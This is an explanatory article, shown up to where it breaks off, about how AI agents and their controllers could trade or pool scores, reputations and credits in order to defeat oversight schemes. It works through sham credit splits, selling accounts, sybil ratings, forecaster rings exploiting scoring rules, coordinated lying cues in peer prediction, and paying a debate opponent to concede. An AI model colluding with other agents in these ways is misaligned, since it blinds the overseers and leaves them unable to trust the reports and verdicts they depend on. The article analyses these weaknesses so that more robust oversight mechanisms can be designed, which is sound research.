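# Trading in reputations, credits and scores in multi-agent AI oversight

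## What scores do in AI oversight, and how they come to be traded

Some schemes for overseeing artificial intelligence have AI agents check one another's work and reward them with scores, such as points, ratings, credits or voting weight. An agent here is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with little human direction. The designers of these schemes want to show that an agent does best by checking honestly, and they usually assume that its score changes only because of what it did inside the scheme. But agents, or the people and firms that run them, may also change scores by buying, selling, borrowing or pooling them.

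Suppose many firms enter their AI agents on a software platform, where some agents write code and others review it. A reviewer earns five credits for each fault that a human engineer confirms. Any agent can spend ten credits to challenge a review, and the platform's overseers take a large balance as a sign of careful work. Reviewers sometimes share a job, so the ledger lets them split the credits. One reviewer passes 100 credits, labelled as a split, to a coding agent whose work it will review next week, and the coding agent's owner pays the reviewer's owner in cash. The coding agent can now file ten challenges against correct findings. The credits also make it look as if it found twenty confirmed faults, when it found none of them. The sale also gives the reviewer a conflict of interest, because its owner has taken money from the owner of an agent it is supposed to inspect.

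The platform is made up, but people are seriously proposing review credits. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), on AI in academic publishing, proposes having AI agents check a paper's argument and technical claims. It also proposes offering human volunteers small honoraria, review credits or professional recognition for checks they can substantiate.

A *score* is any number that a scheme attaches to an agent's account and uses to reward the agent, trust it or decide how much its input counts. A *reputation* is a score that summarises past conduct and is not used up when others consult it. A *credit* is a score that its holder spends, for example on a challenge, an audit or priority in a queue; economists call such a currency *scrip*. A *controller* is the person, firm or AI system that decides what an account does. A *sanctioned channel* is any way the rules provide to gain, lose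 or move a score, such as the ledger's transfer function in the example. A *side channel* is any other route by which agents or their controllers exchange scores, accounts, money or favours. A *side payment* is something of value, such as the cash in the example, that passes through a side channel in return for a score or for conduct that affects one.

Research on this trade has no settled name and is spread across several fields. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), which has language models grade each other, draws on research into peer grading, how a group can pick winners from among its own members, and how to reward honest reports when nobody can check the truth. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) starts from the work of market regulators and surveillance teams. Research on fake accounts comes from computer security, and online games offer years of experience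 with players who sell what they were meant to earn.

### Three families of scheme

In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems whose work is too hard for people to assess directly. Both systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large change to a program might work. One debater writes the code and the other looks for flaws, and they narrow their disagreement until the human only has to check which version of a library is running. The verdict serves as the score. One debater receives a payoff V between −1 and 1, the other receives −V, and training adjusts both models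 based on these payoffs. Some debaters also care who wins for reasons separate from the payoff. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) gives the example of two vendors who want the same order. The *outside value* of a score or verdict is what it is worth to an agent beyond the rewards the scheme itself attaches to it.

In peer review and juries, many agents share the judging, and each agent's score determines how much its judgment counts. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a protocol in which agents decide together what to admit to a shared knowledge base. Each agent has two running totals, α for good outcomes and β for bad ones, both starting at 1, and its reputation is α/(α + β). Accepted contributions and votes that match the final decision add to α, while rejected contributions, losing votes and sanctions add to β. Ignoring the gradual discounting of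 old evidence, an agent with eighteen good outcomes and two bad ones has a reputation of 19/22, or about 0.86. Reputation feeds into voting weight, and an agent must pass one threshold to review and a higher one to file disputes. In a simulation of 100 agents under moderate adversity, the protocol had a precision (the share of accepted entries that deserved acceptance) of 0.826, against 0.791 for plain majority voting. The gap widened under stress, to 0.807 against 0.740. Johnson leaves a full analysis of attackers to later work, so these figures don't show what happens when voting weight is for sale.

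Reputation is also used in marketplaces where agents hire other agents. In *Diagon* (2026), an experimental market, agents post tasks and choose among bidders by price, reputation and proposed approach, and each outcome goes into the agents' records. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind would use reputation to decide both which agents get hired and how closely they are watched. Agents with little trust would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with high reputations would work with minimal intervention. They call reputation a "valuable, intangible asset" and expect agents to behave well in order to protect it. A worker would also deposit something of value, called a *stake*, and forfeit it if a panel of human experts or AI agents found against it, a penalty known as *slashing*. In *AgentReputation* (2026), Chishti, Oyinloye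 and Li add separate records for separate kinds of work, so that 500 debugging jobs don't help an agent that applies to do a security audit. Real marketplaces are cruder. A later update to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) lists sites such as ClawGig and Dotblack that appeared in early 2026, and describes cheap entry, limited verification and rudimentary reputation systems.

ERC-8004 is the closest thing these markets have to common infrastructure. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) first drafted this proposed public standard, which went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. It defines three registries: an identity registry that gives each agent a numbered public token, a reputation registry where clients file feedback under that number, and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues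 (2026) tracked the standard on three blockchains until 13 May 2026. They found the identity and reputation registries in use but no confirmed public deployment of the validation registry.

### Why honest checking is supposed to pay

Much of the theory comes from the economics of delegation. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues for applying it to AI. A principal, which can be a person or a supervising model, gives a task to an agent that has information the principal lacks and may have different goals. AI agents see their own documents and tool results, nobody can reliably read their intentions from their parameters, and they may reveal their reasoning selectively or not at all. Monitoring everything they do would defeat the purpose of delegating. If their goals also differ from the principal's, the result is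 agency loss, a gap between what the principal wanted and what it gets. Economists distinguish two sources of this loss: adverse selection, where an agent hides what it is before getting the job, and moral hazard, where it hides what it does afterwards.

Scores can be traded even if language models are not the calculating agents of economic theory, because a controller who wants money is enough to motivate the trade. Rauba and colleagues argue that the assumption of calculating agents fits models better than it fits people, since training optimises models for an objective. That inference seems hasty, because a model shaped by rewards need not go on to pursue them.

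As a remedy, they recommend mechanism design, which means writing the rules so that self-interested agents do what the designer wants. They give the example of a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the worker digs. The worker finds either $500 or $2,000 worth of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the worker slacks off and the owner can expect $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 for the larger find and nothing otherwise, the worker digs hard and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

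An *incentive guarantee* is a proof or argument that honest conduct is each agent's best choice under the scheme's rules. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yu (2026) seeks one for online shops run by language models, where a reputation penalty should make honesty the merchant's best response even though the platform never learns the truth. Debate theorists have proved stronger results, for example that honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does in the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

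Such guarantees usually assume that a score reflects its holder's own conduct and that agents cannot compensate one another. Trade breaks both assumptions. A miner who can borrow a neighbour's nuggets on weighing day collects the $100 without digging. Compensation between agents changes their incentives. Rauba and colleagues write an agent's payoff as v = u + m, where u is how much the agent likes the outcome and m is the payment the designer sets. A side payment adds a third term, s, which the designer neither sets nor sees, so honesty may maximise u + m without maximising u + m + s.

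A model in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) helps show when a bribe would work. A solver produces an answer and an auditor decides whether to check it. If the auditor catches an error, the solver loses reward and the auditor earns one, less the cost of checking. Suppose these rewards were money, and a catch would cost the solver 10 and bring the auditor 2 after costs. Both would then be better off if the solver paid the auditor anything between 2 and 10 to look away. Such a bargain is ruled out only if the auditor's net reward is at least as large as the solver's loss. Agarwal and colleagues mention collusion and cite an older proposal from the economics of law enforcement to pay enforcers enough that colluding isn't worthwhile. But an overseer can match only the losses it knows about. If a passed answer also wins the solver's owner a contract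 worth 1,000, the owner could offer the auditor far more than the reward for catching the error.

### Four kinds of trade

What the overseer can still see depends heavily on what changes hands.

| Trade | What moves | Who gains | What the overseer still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a balance | Credits, from one account to another | The buyer can spend what it did not earn; the seller gets money or favours | Two changed balances, perhaps with an innocent label on the transfer |
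| Moving an account | A key or token, with the whole record attached | The buyer inherits trust; the seller cashes in its record | The same account with the same history |
| Paying for conduct | A rating, vote, concession or silence, in return for payment | The payer gets a better score or verdict; the seller gets more than honesty would bring | An ordinary rating, vote or concession |
| Lending | Any of the above, for a limited time | The borrower passes a check or wins a vote; the lender earns a fee | Whatever was in place at the moment of checking |

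The platform's reviewer moved a balance. If the ledger records transfers, it will include this one, but someone still has to work out that the split was a sham.

An account can be easier to sell. In Johnson's protocol an agent's permanent identity is an API key, a string of characters that a program presents to identify its account, so anyone who obtains the key can vote with the weight the account has earned. The first draft of ERC-8004 mentioned transferable tokens only as a possible future direction, but a later revision, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, made every agent a token that its owner can transfer, with the feedback still filed under the agent's number. On the deployed version a transfer clears the agent's payment wallet, as Xiong and colleagues describe, but the record stays. The standard therefore permits the transfer, even if it does not sanction payment for it. *Tempting the Agent*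 (2026) studies an owner who can either keep a good reputation for what it will earn later or abuse it for a quick gain, in a market where an agent's identity need not lead back to any accountable person or organisation. If that owner can also sell the agent, the temptation to abuse its reputation passes to a buyer who did not build it.

Agents can trade conduct without transferring any score. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates a conference in which 50 language-model agents submit papers and review each other's. A reviewer can report its honest score, mark a rival down by two levels or give an ally the top score. The chance of an audit is 1%, and the penalty is a two-round suspension. The simulation includes two rings of five allies, and in some runs ring members aim to get the whole ring's papers accepted. They exchange top scores with each other. Such a ring is a *coalition*, a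 group of agents that chooses its actions jointly and can share the proceeds. One controller can get the same effect alone with *sybil accounts*, several accounts that it runs and presents as independent. ERC-8004 forbids an agent's owner or operators from rating it, but the owner can still rate the agent from a second account under another address. In that case there is no payment between strangers to detect.

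Lending suits any scheme that checks scores only at certain times. An agent that needs a high balance to join a review panel, or a stake to take a job, may need it for only an hour. Borrowing a stake also weakens the threat of slashing, because the lender bears any loss it can't recover from the borrower.

### Scores that nobody holds

Some schemes give agents nothing to trade. In debate training as Irving and colleagues describe it, each debate is a separate game. The verdict changes the model's parameters, but the model keeps no points afterwards. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues say an agent has an incentive toward some behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model thinks about rewards. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that doesn't train its judges. For each text, the software predicts how reliable every available AI judge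 will be, picks the best few and weights their opinions by the prediction, so judges carry no score from one text to the next.

A controller can sell a reputation in Johnson's protocol or on ERC-8004 because the reputation persists, somebody controls it, and it can be used later. A training signal cannot be sold that way, but conduct can be sold in both cases, provided the seller or its controller has some way of being paid. For example, if two vendors' AI systems debate before a customer's judge, one vendor can pay for the other's system to concede, even though neither system owns any points.

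*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) is an intermediate case. Its models compete in duels during training, and the other models score them from 1 to 10, with each judge's marks weighted by its reputation. If a judge with reputation 3 gives a 9 and a judge with reputation 1 gives a 5, the weighted average is 8. The duel then changes the two contestants' reputations, which carry over to the next round. An outsider has no obvious way to buy one of these reputations, because they exist only inside the training run. But the models could in principle trade favours. A judge with a high reputation could raise an ally's reputation by giving it high marks, and the ally's marks would then count for more when the judge competes.

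## Pooling scores among forecasters and reviewers

Agents can profit from a joint deal even when the scheme gives them no score to transfer. Economists have worked out the gains exactly for forecasting. Suppose an overseer wants to know how likely a software update is to crash a system. It asks several agents for a probability, waits for the outcome and pays each agent according to how good its forecast was. Although each agent's pay depends only on its own report and the outcome, the agents can agree beforehand on what to report and pay each other afterwards.

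### Why a lone forecaster tells the truth

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. The rule is *strictly proper* if an agent can maximize its expected payment only by reporting its true belief. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which Brier published in 1950. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) write it as a payment in dollars in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*. An agent that reports a probability p of rain receives 1 − (1 − p)² if it rains and 1 − p² if it doesn't. A report of 60% earns $0.84 if it rains and $0.64 if it doesn't.

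Suppose the agent really believes that the chance of rain is b. Its expected payment for reporting p is

b × [1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − b) × [1 − p²] = 1 − b(1 − b) − (p − b)².

The agent's report affects only the last term, which is zero when p = b and a loss otherwise. The agent therefore does best only by reporting honestly, and the expected loss from a false report is the square of the difference between p and b. Misstating a forecast by 30 percentage points costs the agent nine cents on average, and misstating it by 10 points costs one cent.

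### Three forecasters make a deal

Three agents put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. If they all report honestly, they earn a total of $2.38 if it rains and $1.78 if it doesn't. If they all report 60%, the average of their beliefs, they earn a total of $2.52 if it rains and $1.92 if it doesn't, which is 14 cents more in either case.

None of the forecasters would report 60% without compensation, because the 40% forecaster expects to lose 4 cents by doing so, the 50% forecaster 1 cent and the 90% forecaster 9 cents. They need side payments that depend on the weather, and the following set works.

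| Belief | Honest pay (rain / dry) | Pay for reporting 60% (rain / dry) | Side payment (rain / dry) | Final pay (rain / dry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.64 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.64 | −0.16 / +0.24 | 0.68 / 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.64 | −0.04 / +0.16 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.99 / 0.19 | 0.84 / 0.64 | +0.20 / −0.40 | 1.04 / 0.24 |
| Total | 2.38 / 1.78 | 2.52 / 1.92 | 0 / 0 | 2.52 / 1.92 |

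The 40% forecaster ends up 4 cents ahead of honest reporting in either weather, and the other two end up 5 cents ahead.

A forecast can be treated as a bet on rain, whose size is the difference between what the agent gets if it rains and what it gets if it doesn't. A 40% report is a bet of −0.20, a 50% report a bet of zero and a 90% report a bet of +0.80, which makes 0.60 in total. Three reports of 60% are three bets of 0.20, which also make 0.60. The extra money comes from getting the same exposure to the weather at a lower cost. Under the quadratic rule, each further unit of bet costs more than the one before it, so three equal bets cost less than one large bet and a small opposing one.

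Every strictly proper rule has this feature, since without it an agent wouldn't have a single best bet for each belief. In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, Chun and Shachter (2012, first presented in 2011) proved that when forecasters of a yes-or-no event disagree, and each one's pay follows any strictly proper rule, there is a common report that earns them more in total whatever happens. They call this riskless gain *arbitrage*. For events with more than two outcomes, they proved the same for the three most common rules (quadratic, logarithmic and spherical). Under the quadratic rule, the gain is the sum of the squared distances between the forecasters' beliefs and their average, so two forecasters at 20% and 80% gain nine times as much by pooling as two at 40% and 60%.

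The members don't have to know much, or even that they are members. Chun and Shachter describe an intermediary, such as a web portal, that collects forecasts and promises each forecaster exactly what the market would have paid for theirs, which gives them an incentive to be honest with the portal. The portal then submits the common report under all their names and keeps the difference between what the market pays and what it owes the forecasters. It doesn't need to know anything about the weather. A company that routes an overseer's questions to several AI agents is well placed to do this. If one controller runs all three agents, it can skip the side payments, because all the money reaches the same owner.

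### What the overseer loses

The overseer in the example pays 14 cents more but learns less, because all three agents report the same probability. Honest reports would have ranged from 40% to 90%, which would have suggested that the question is hard or that some agent has information the others lack.

Pooling also hides the differences between forecasters. If it rains, honest reports would earn the three members 0.64, 0.75 and 0.99, which is evidence about who forecasts well. Pooled reports earn them 0.84 each. If the ring does this on every question, its members all finish with identical records, and a scheme that gives more voting weight or better jobs to accurate forecasters will give them to all three. The weakest member has in effect acquired part of the strongest member's reputation without any transfer of scores.

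An overseer with good reason to trust the 90% forecaster might give its report half the weight and the other two a quarter each, for a combined forecast of 67.5%. But when the forecasters act as a ring and all report 60%, the combined forecast is 60% whatever weights the overseer chooses.

Chun and Shachter acknowledge that under the quadratic rule, collusion costs an overseer only money if it wanted only the plain average of the forecasts. Freeman and colleagues argue against assuming that such deals are too hard to arrange to be common. They note that organisers often have forecasters deliberate in small groups before reporting, which improves accuracy but also gives them the chance to collude. AI agents that share a message channel always have that chance.

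### Rules that leave a ring nothing to gain

With only two forecasters, the remedy is easy. The overseer gives each a reward equal to its own score minus the other's, so the rewards always add up to zero and the two can't gain jointly. Each forecaster still does best by being honest, because it can't affect the score subtracted from its own.

The trick fails with more than two forecasters. The natural extension pays each forecaster its own score minus the group's average, which makes the scheme self-financing. Chun and Shachter show that any coalition of at least two forecasters, short of the entire group, can still profit, now at the expense of the forecasters outside it. If the three in the example belong to a group of six, pooling brings them 7 cents instead of 14, and the other three lose those 7 cents. A coalition gains most when it includes about half the group, and the honest half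 has less reason to stay because it loses money.

Freeman and colleagues found several partial remedies. One is strictly proper and prevents arbitrage as long as nobody may report a probability too close to 0 or 1. It is hard to use because it raises a quantity based on everyone's reports to a very high power. For five forecasters whose reports must stay between 10% and 90%, the power has to exceed 35, and they estimate that payments could reach about 10¹³. Scaling all the payments down would leave almost nothing at stake on questions where the reports average about 50%.

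Another of their rules gives up some strictness. It pays a dollar to each forecaster who was on the right side of 50%, and pays every forecaster the same small fraction of the median report's quadratic score. For the three forecasters in the example, the median is 50% and the fraction is a quarter. If it rains, the 50% and 90% forecasters get about $1.19 each and the 40% forecaster gets $0.19. No coalition can gain both if it rains and if it stays dry. However, changing a report affects payments only if the report is the median or the change moves it across the median or 50%, so an agent at 90% has little reason to work out whether the true probability is nearer 80%.

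Chun and Shachter had thought it unlikely that any strictly proper rule could exclude arbitrage completely. Neyman and Roughgarden found one in 2021, and Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, sets out the proof. Let m be the number of forecasters, and let S(x) = 1 − (1 − x)² be the quadratic score for giving probability x to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, forecaster i receives

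S(pᵢ) − (m − 1)² × S(a) + k × a,

where pᵢ is the probability it gave to the actual outcome and a is the average probability the others gave to it. The constant k must be either negative or at least 2(m − 1)².

The score S(pᵢ) gives each forecaster a reason to be honest, and it is the only term that depends on the forecaster's own report. The term in S(a) lowers a forecaster's reward when the others do well. It is weighted so that a coalition's total reward depends only on the sum of its members' reports, which means they gain nothing by all reporting their average. The term k × a ensures that any change in that sum lowers the coalition's total reward in one of the two outcomes.

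The proof is short when k is exactly 2(m − 1)². The formula then reduces to S(pᵢ) plus the square of the sum of everyone else's probabilities. Suppose it rains, and let T be the sum of all the reports. Forecaster i receives

2pᵢ − pᵢ² + (T − pᵢ)² = T² + 2pᵢ − 2Tpᵢ.

The squares of pᵢ cancel, so if a coalition has g members whose reports add up to X, its total pay when it rains is gT² + 2X − 2TX. With the outsiders' reports fixed, this depends only on X, and it increases with X for any coalition of two or more. If it stays dry, the same formula applies to the probabilities of no rain, which add up to g − X, so total pay falls as X rises. Changing X therefore lowers the coalition's pay in one kind of weather, and rearranging reports without changing X doesn't affect its pay.

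The three forecasters would now earn a total of 6.84 if it rains and 3.84 if it stays dry, whether they report honestly or all report 60%. But a less accurate forecaster can earn more than a more accurate one, because most of each payment depends on what the others reported. If it rains, the forecaster who reported 90% receives 1.80 and the one who reported 40% receives 2.60. With a negative k, the most accurate forecaster earns the most, but otherwise an overseer cannot use these payments as reputations. The overseer would have to compute accuracy separately, and if the agents value that record, they have a reason to trade again.

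### Gains that are only expected

Arbitrage requires a gain in every outcome, but colluding forecasters may accept a gain on average, and Neyman shows that the 2021 rule permits one. For example, three forecasters who all put the chance of rain at 50% each earn 1.75 under the simplified rule if they report honestly, whether or not it rains. If they all report that rain is certain, each earns 5 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, for an average of 2.50. With k just below zero, three forecasters who are all sure it will rain would each expect to earn about 3 more by all reporting that rain is impossible. This doesn't count as arbitrage because they would lose by it if the day turned out dry, an outcome they are sure won't happen.

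In this kind of deal, which Neyman calls *expected arbitrage*, the coalition's expected total pay rises according to at least one member's beliefs and falls according to no member's. He proves that the members can always split the proceeds so that nobody expects to lose and somebody expects to gain. Each member receives what they would have earned by reporting honestly, plus an equal share of the coalition's gain or loss. A cautious human expert might refuse such a gamble, but an AI agent that answers thousands of separate questions faces less risk because chance gains and losses mostly cancel out.

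Neyman leaves open whether any strictly proper rule excludes expected arbitrage. In September 2024, Edwards claimed in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* that one does, but withdrew the paper that November, so it doesn't settle the question. Edwards proposed adding chance to the payments so that experts couldn't coordinate their lies in advance. There is reason to doubt that random matching alone can do this. Suppose the overseer draws pairs at random and pays each forecaster the difference between its score and its partner's. Averaged over the draw, each payment is a constant multiple of the payment under the self-financing rule. If our three forecasters belong to a group of six and all report 60% before the draw, they still gain 8.4 cents on average, whatever the weather. The draw makes the gain less certain, but it also makes everyone's pay depend partly on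 luck.

### Money from outside the group

All these theorems compare what a coalition earns from the overseer with what it could earn by lying. They don't count money from anyone else. Suppose an agent believes there is a 30% chance that a vendor's update will crash the system, and the vendor wants it to report 10%. Under the quadratic rule, that lie costs the agent 4 cents on average. It costs the same under Neyman and Roughgarden's rule, because an agent's report affects its payment only through its own score. Any bribe over 4 cents makes the lie worthwhile. Multiplying all payments by 1,000 raises the price to $40, which is still very little if a contract depends on the forecast. Small distortions cost even less, because the cost is proportional to the square of the change in the estimate.

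Research on reviewing has the same gap. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), which models how strangers come to collude in peer review, notes that mechanism design in that field has focused on reviewers who have no interest in any specific outcome or who are also authors. Repeated-game models mostly describe a reviewer's relationship with the venue rather than with another reviewer.

Agents may also reach a joint strategy without making a deal. According to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), language models acting as pricing agents settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to collude. The survey concludes that the classical conditions against coalitions do not cover this behavior. In forecasting, a scoring rule without arbitrage removes one source of profit that learning agents might discover by chance, but they could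 still discover profits from expected arbitrage.

### When nobody can check the answer

The overseer often never sees an outcome. For example, it may be unable to establish whether a long argument is sound or a piece of code is secure. *Peer prediction* tries to reward honesty in such cases by scoring each agent's report against another agent's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarises the original method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in which an agent scores higher the better its report predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. If all agents share the same prior beliefs, each does best by reporting honestly as long as the others do.

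Suppose half of all patches contain a fault, and each of two reviewers judges a patch correctly 80% of the time. A reviewer that sees a fault should expect the other to see one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, while a reviewer that sees no fault should put that probability at 32%. The overseer does this conversion itself, treating a report of "fault" as a 68% forecast that the other reviewer will report a fault, and scores the forecast by the quadratic rule. If both reviewers are honest, each scores 0.78 on average. A reviewer that sees a fault but reports none can expect only 0.65.

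If the two agree to report "fault" every time, each scores 0.90, more than they would by reporting honestly, and neither has to read the patch. Once one reviewer always reports "fault", the other does best by doing the same. *Theorist Toolbox* explains that honesty is one equilibrium among many, and that uninformative equilibria can yield scores at least as high. It also describes a different failure, in which a method for having language models do economic theory produced a peer-prediction scheme for honest grading. The method's internal reviewer rejected the scheme because the score did not depend statistically on what the grader itself had observed, which left the grader no reason to report its observation.

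Later designs remove the reward for empty agreement. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one language model generates answers and several others, the discriminators, mark each answer correct or incorrect. For each pair of discriminators, the scheme splits the answers into two batches. In each batch, it multiplies the number of answers both marked correct by the number both marked incorrect. It then subtracts the number only the first marked correct times the number only the second marked correct. The pair's score is the product of the two batch results. Two discriminators that mark everything correct score zero, because they have no shared "incorrect" marks and no disagreements. Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of over 10% compared with existing methods on standard question sets, and that models with 7 billion parameters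 matched or beat models with 65 billion.

Discriminators can still earn more under the payment formula by coordinating their lies more carefully. Suppose half the answers are correct, each discriminator is right 80% of the time, and each batch holds ten answers. Two honest discriminators then earn about 66 on average. If they agree to mark an answer "correct" whenever it has an even number of words, and this splits each batch evenly, they earn 625. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is best whatever strategies the others choose, but a proof of this kind assumes that each agent bases its mark on its own judgement of the answer, so it doesn't cover agents that follow an agreed cue both can see. In their system, training also keeps each discriminator close to a reference policy such as truthful reporting, which should make such a code hard to learn. An overseer can't apply this constraint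 to agents that outsiders train and run.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to written answers. A separate and usually small model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant is credited with the increase in log-probability. The idea is that honest, informative answers help predict what others will write. If all the models have the same prior beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff.

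Peer prediction has worked well against models that deceive on their own. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers that peer prediction had ranked. This recovered most of the lost accuracy with an expert of only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. In evaluations, ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the expert. But the expert must be chosen carefully. In one comparison, scores correlated with correctness at 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters, but at −0.16 when it had 7 billion, which means wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert.

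Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover only lone deceivers, and they call collusion an open problem, but they did test groups with several deceivers. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored below the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a much smaller expert, of 360 million parameters, honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The experiment did not test whether deceivers did better by colluding, and collusion could do more damage than numbers alone. Participants that agreed to include the same long and unusual passage would make each other's answers much easier to predict, whether or not the passage was true. With four participants, a deceiver needs to recruit only one partner to make up half the group.

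## Debate when the loser can be paid

Under peer prediction, deceivers can profit by agreeing with each other. Debate instead has two AI systems compete in a zero-sum contest before a judge who knows less than they do. If system A makes a false claim, system B can win by exposing it. B loses that incentive if A can offer it more for losing than it would gain by winning.

### Why exposing a false claim should pay

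Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday, where system A suggests Alaska and system B suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali until A points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and B replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of objections until it reaches a point the judge can settle, so the judge doesn't have to compare every destination. Each system gains by raising the best objection it knows. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call that their central claim and leave it to experiments to show where it holds.

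"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which two programs looked at a handwritten digit and took turns showing single pixels to a third program acting as judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The experimenters decided in advance which program would be honest, so they did not test what happens when the honest side would rather lose.

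Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both systems whenever both act honestly. They warned that nobody can define honesty in advance, so the two could collude on statements that sound consistent but are all false. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* likewise argues that debate has to be a *zero-sum* game, where the two payoffs always add up to zero, and that various helpful-looking changes might break it.

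Later protocols deal with a different weakness, which is that A can sometimes break a false claim into parts so that neither system can tell which part contains the error. For example, A might claim that a very large number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges and say that no range contains a factor. Both systems can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor could take more computing power than either has. In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, B estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the error. A earns points by showing that an estimate is too high or too low, which it can't do reliably if it can't locate the error either. The protocol works only for arguments that don't depend on small changes in these probabilities. A version from July 2026 redefines that condition to correct a mistake in the main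 theorem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same class of problems with simpler rules. B can either show that A's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, or pick one part for closer inspection. Suppose A says that two thirds of the published studies support its claim, but at most half do. A must have misreported at least one in six of all the studies, which is at least a quarter of the studies it relies on. If B picks one of the studies A relies on at random, it has at least a one-in-four chance of catching A. Repeating the debate raises the chance. Honesty is B's best strategy on each question, whereas the prover-estimator proof covers only B's average result.

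### The price of silence

All these guarantees assume that the debaters value only points. Suppose the winner receives +1 point and the loser −1. A point is worth wA to A and wB to B, and a false verdict is worth V to A outside the debate. A has made an error that B can expose.

If B exposes it, A ends up with −wA and B with +wB. If B keeps quiet, A ends up with wA + V and B with −wB. Silence is therefore worth 2wA + V to A and costs B 2wB, so the two can strike a deal exactly when

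2wA + V > 2wB.

Any payment between those two amounts leaves both systems better off. If wA and wB are both 1 and V is 0, each side of the inequality equals 2 and there is no deal. If V is 3, any payment between 2 and 5 leaves both better off. A payment of 3.5 leaves each system 1.5 better off than if B had spoken up.

The forecasters in the previous section gained by pooling because their joint report raised the total the overseer gave out. Debaters can't raise the total, because their points add up to zero whoever wins. Two debaters that value points equally and care about nothing else therefore have no gain to share. But the rules fix only the number of points, not what a point is worth to each debater or what the verdict is worth outside the debate. If a point is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, A can pay B between 2 and 4 to lose, and both gain even if the verdict has no outside value (V = 0).

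B may also lose something from a false verdict, and that loss belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality. If two vendors' systems argue over an order that is worth 3 to either vendor, both sides of the inequality equal 5 and the deal fails. The deal becomes possible again if the order is worth more to the vendor whose system is in the wrong. The customer may lose far more than either vendor gains, but that loss doesn't affect the deal because the customer isn't a party to it.

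A can pay B less to stay silent about an error that is hard to prove. In the example with V = 3, if B's objection would persuade the judge only half the time, B loses 1 on average by staying silent and A gains 2.5. Both can therefore still gain from a deal, at half the price it would have if the objection were certain to succeed.

In a real protocol, a much smaller payment can be enough. In prover-estimator debate, A receives 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ of a point if its opening answer matches B's opening estimate, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts and d is the number of levels into which the debate breaks the claim down. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256 of a point. If B were paid to lose, it could declare full confidence in a false answer, and A could then accept all of B's later estimates. B would lose about 1/256 of a point.

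Raising the stakes doesn't prevent the deal. If every point becomes worth 1,000 times as much to both systems, B will ask for more, but A will also gain more by winning, and they will still have V to divide. The overseer could instead pay B a bonus for each error it exposes, without taking the money from A. With V = 3, a bonus worth 3 or more would rule out the deal. But the payoffs would no longer add up to zero, and the pair could profit by having A plant errors for B to find.

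An overseer would also struggle to tell when B has been paid to miss a problem. In the example of the published studies, an honest B that picks one study at random may miss three times in four, so a paid B that always picks sound studies would look no worse than unlucky. An honest B would have only a 0.3% chance of missing in all 20 of 20 debates, but this doesn't help the overseer much, because B would also find nothing in 20 debates if the claim were true, and the overseer doesn't know whether it is. An overseer with enough computing power could make the random pick itself, because A's claims determine the right odds, and this would leave B with less to sell.

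### Trading one debate for another

The two systems don't need money if they meet in more than one debate. Suppose A is wrong in the first debate and B in the second. Suppose also that a point in the first is worth 5 to A and 1 to B, and a point in the second is worth 1 to A and 5 to B.

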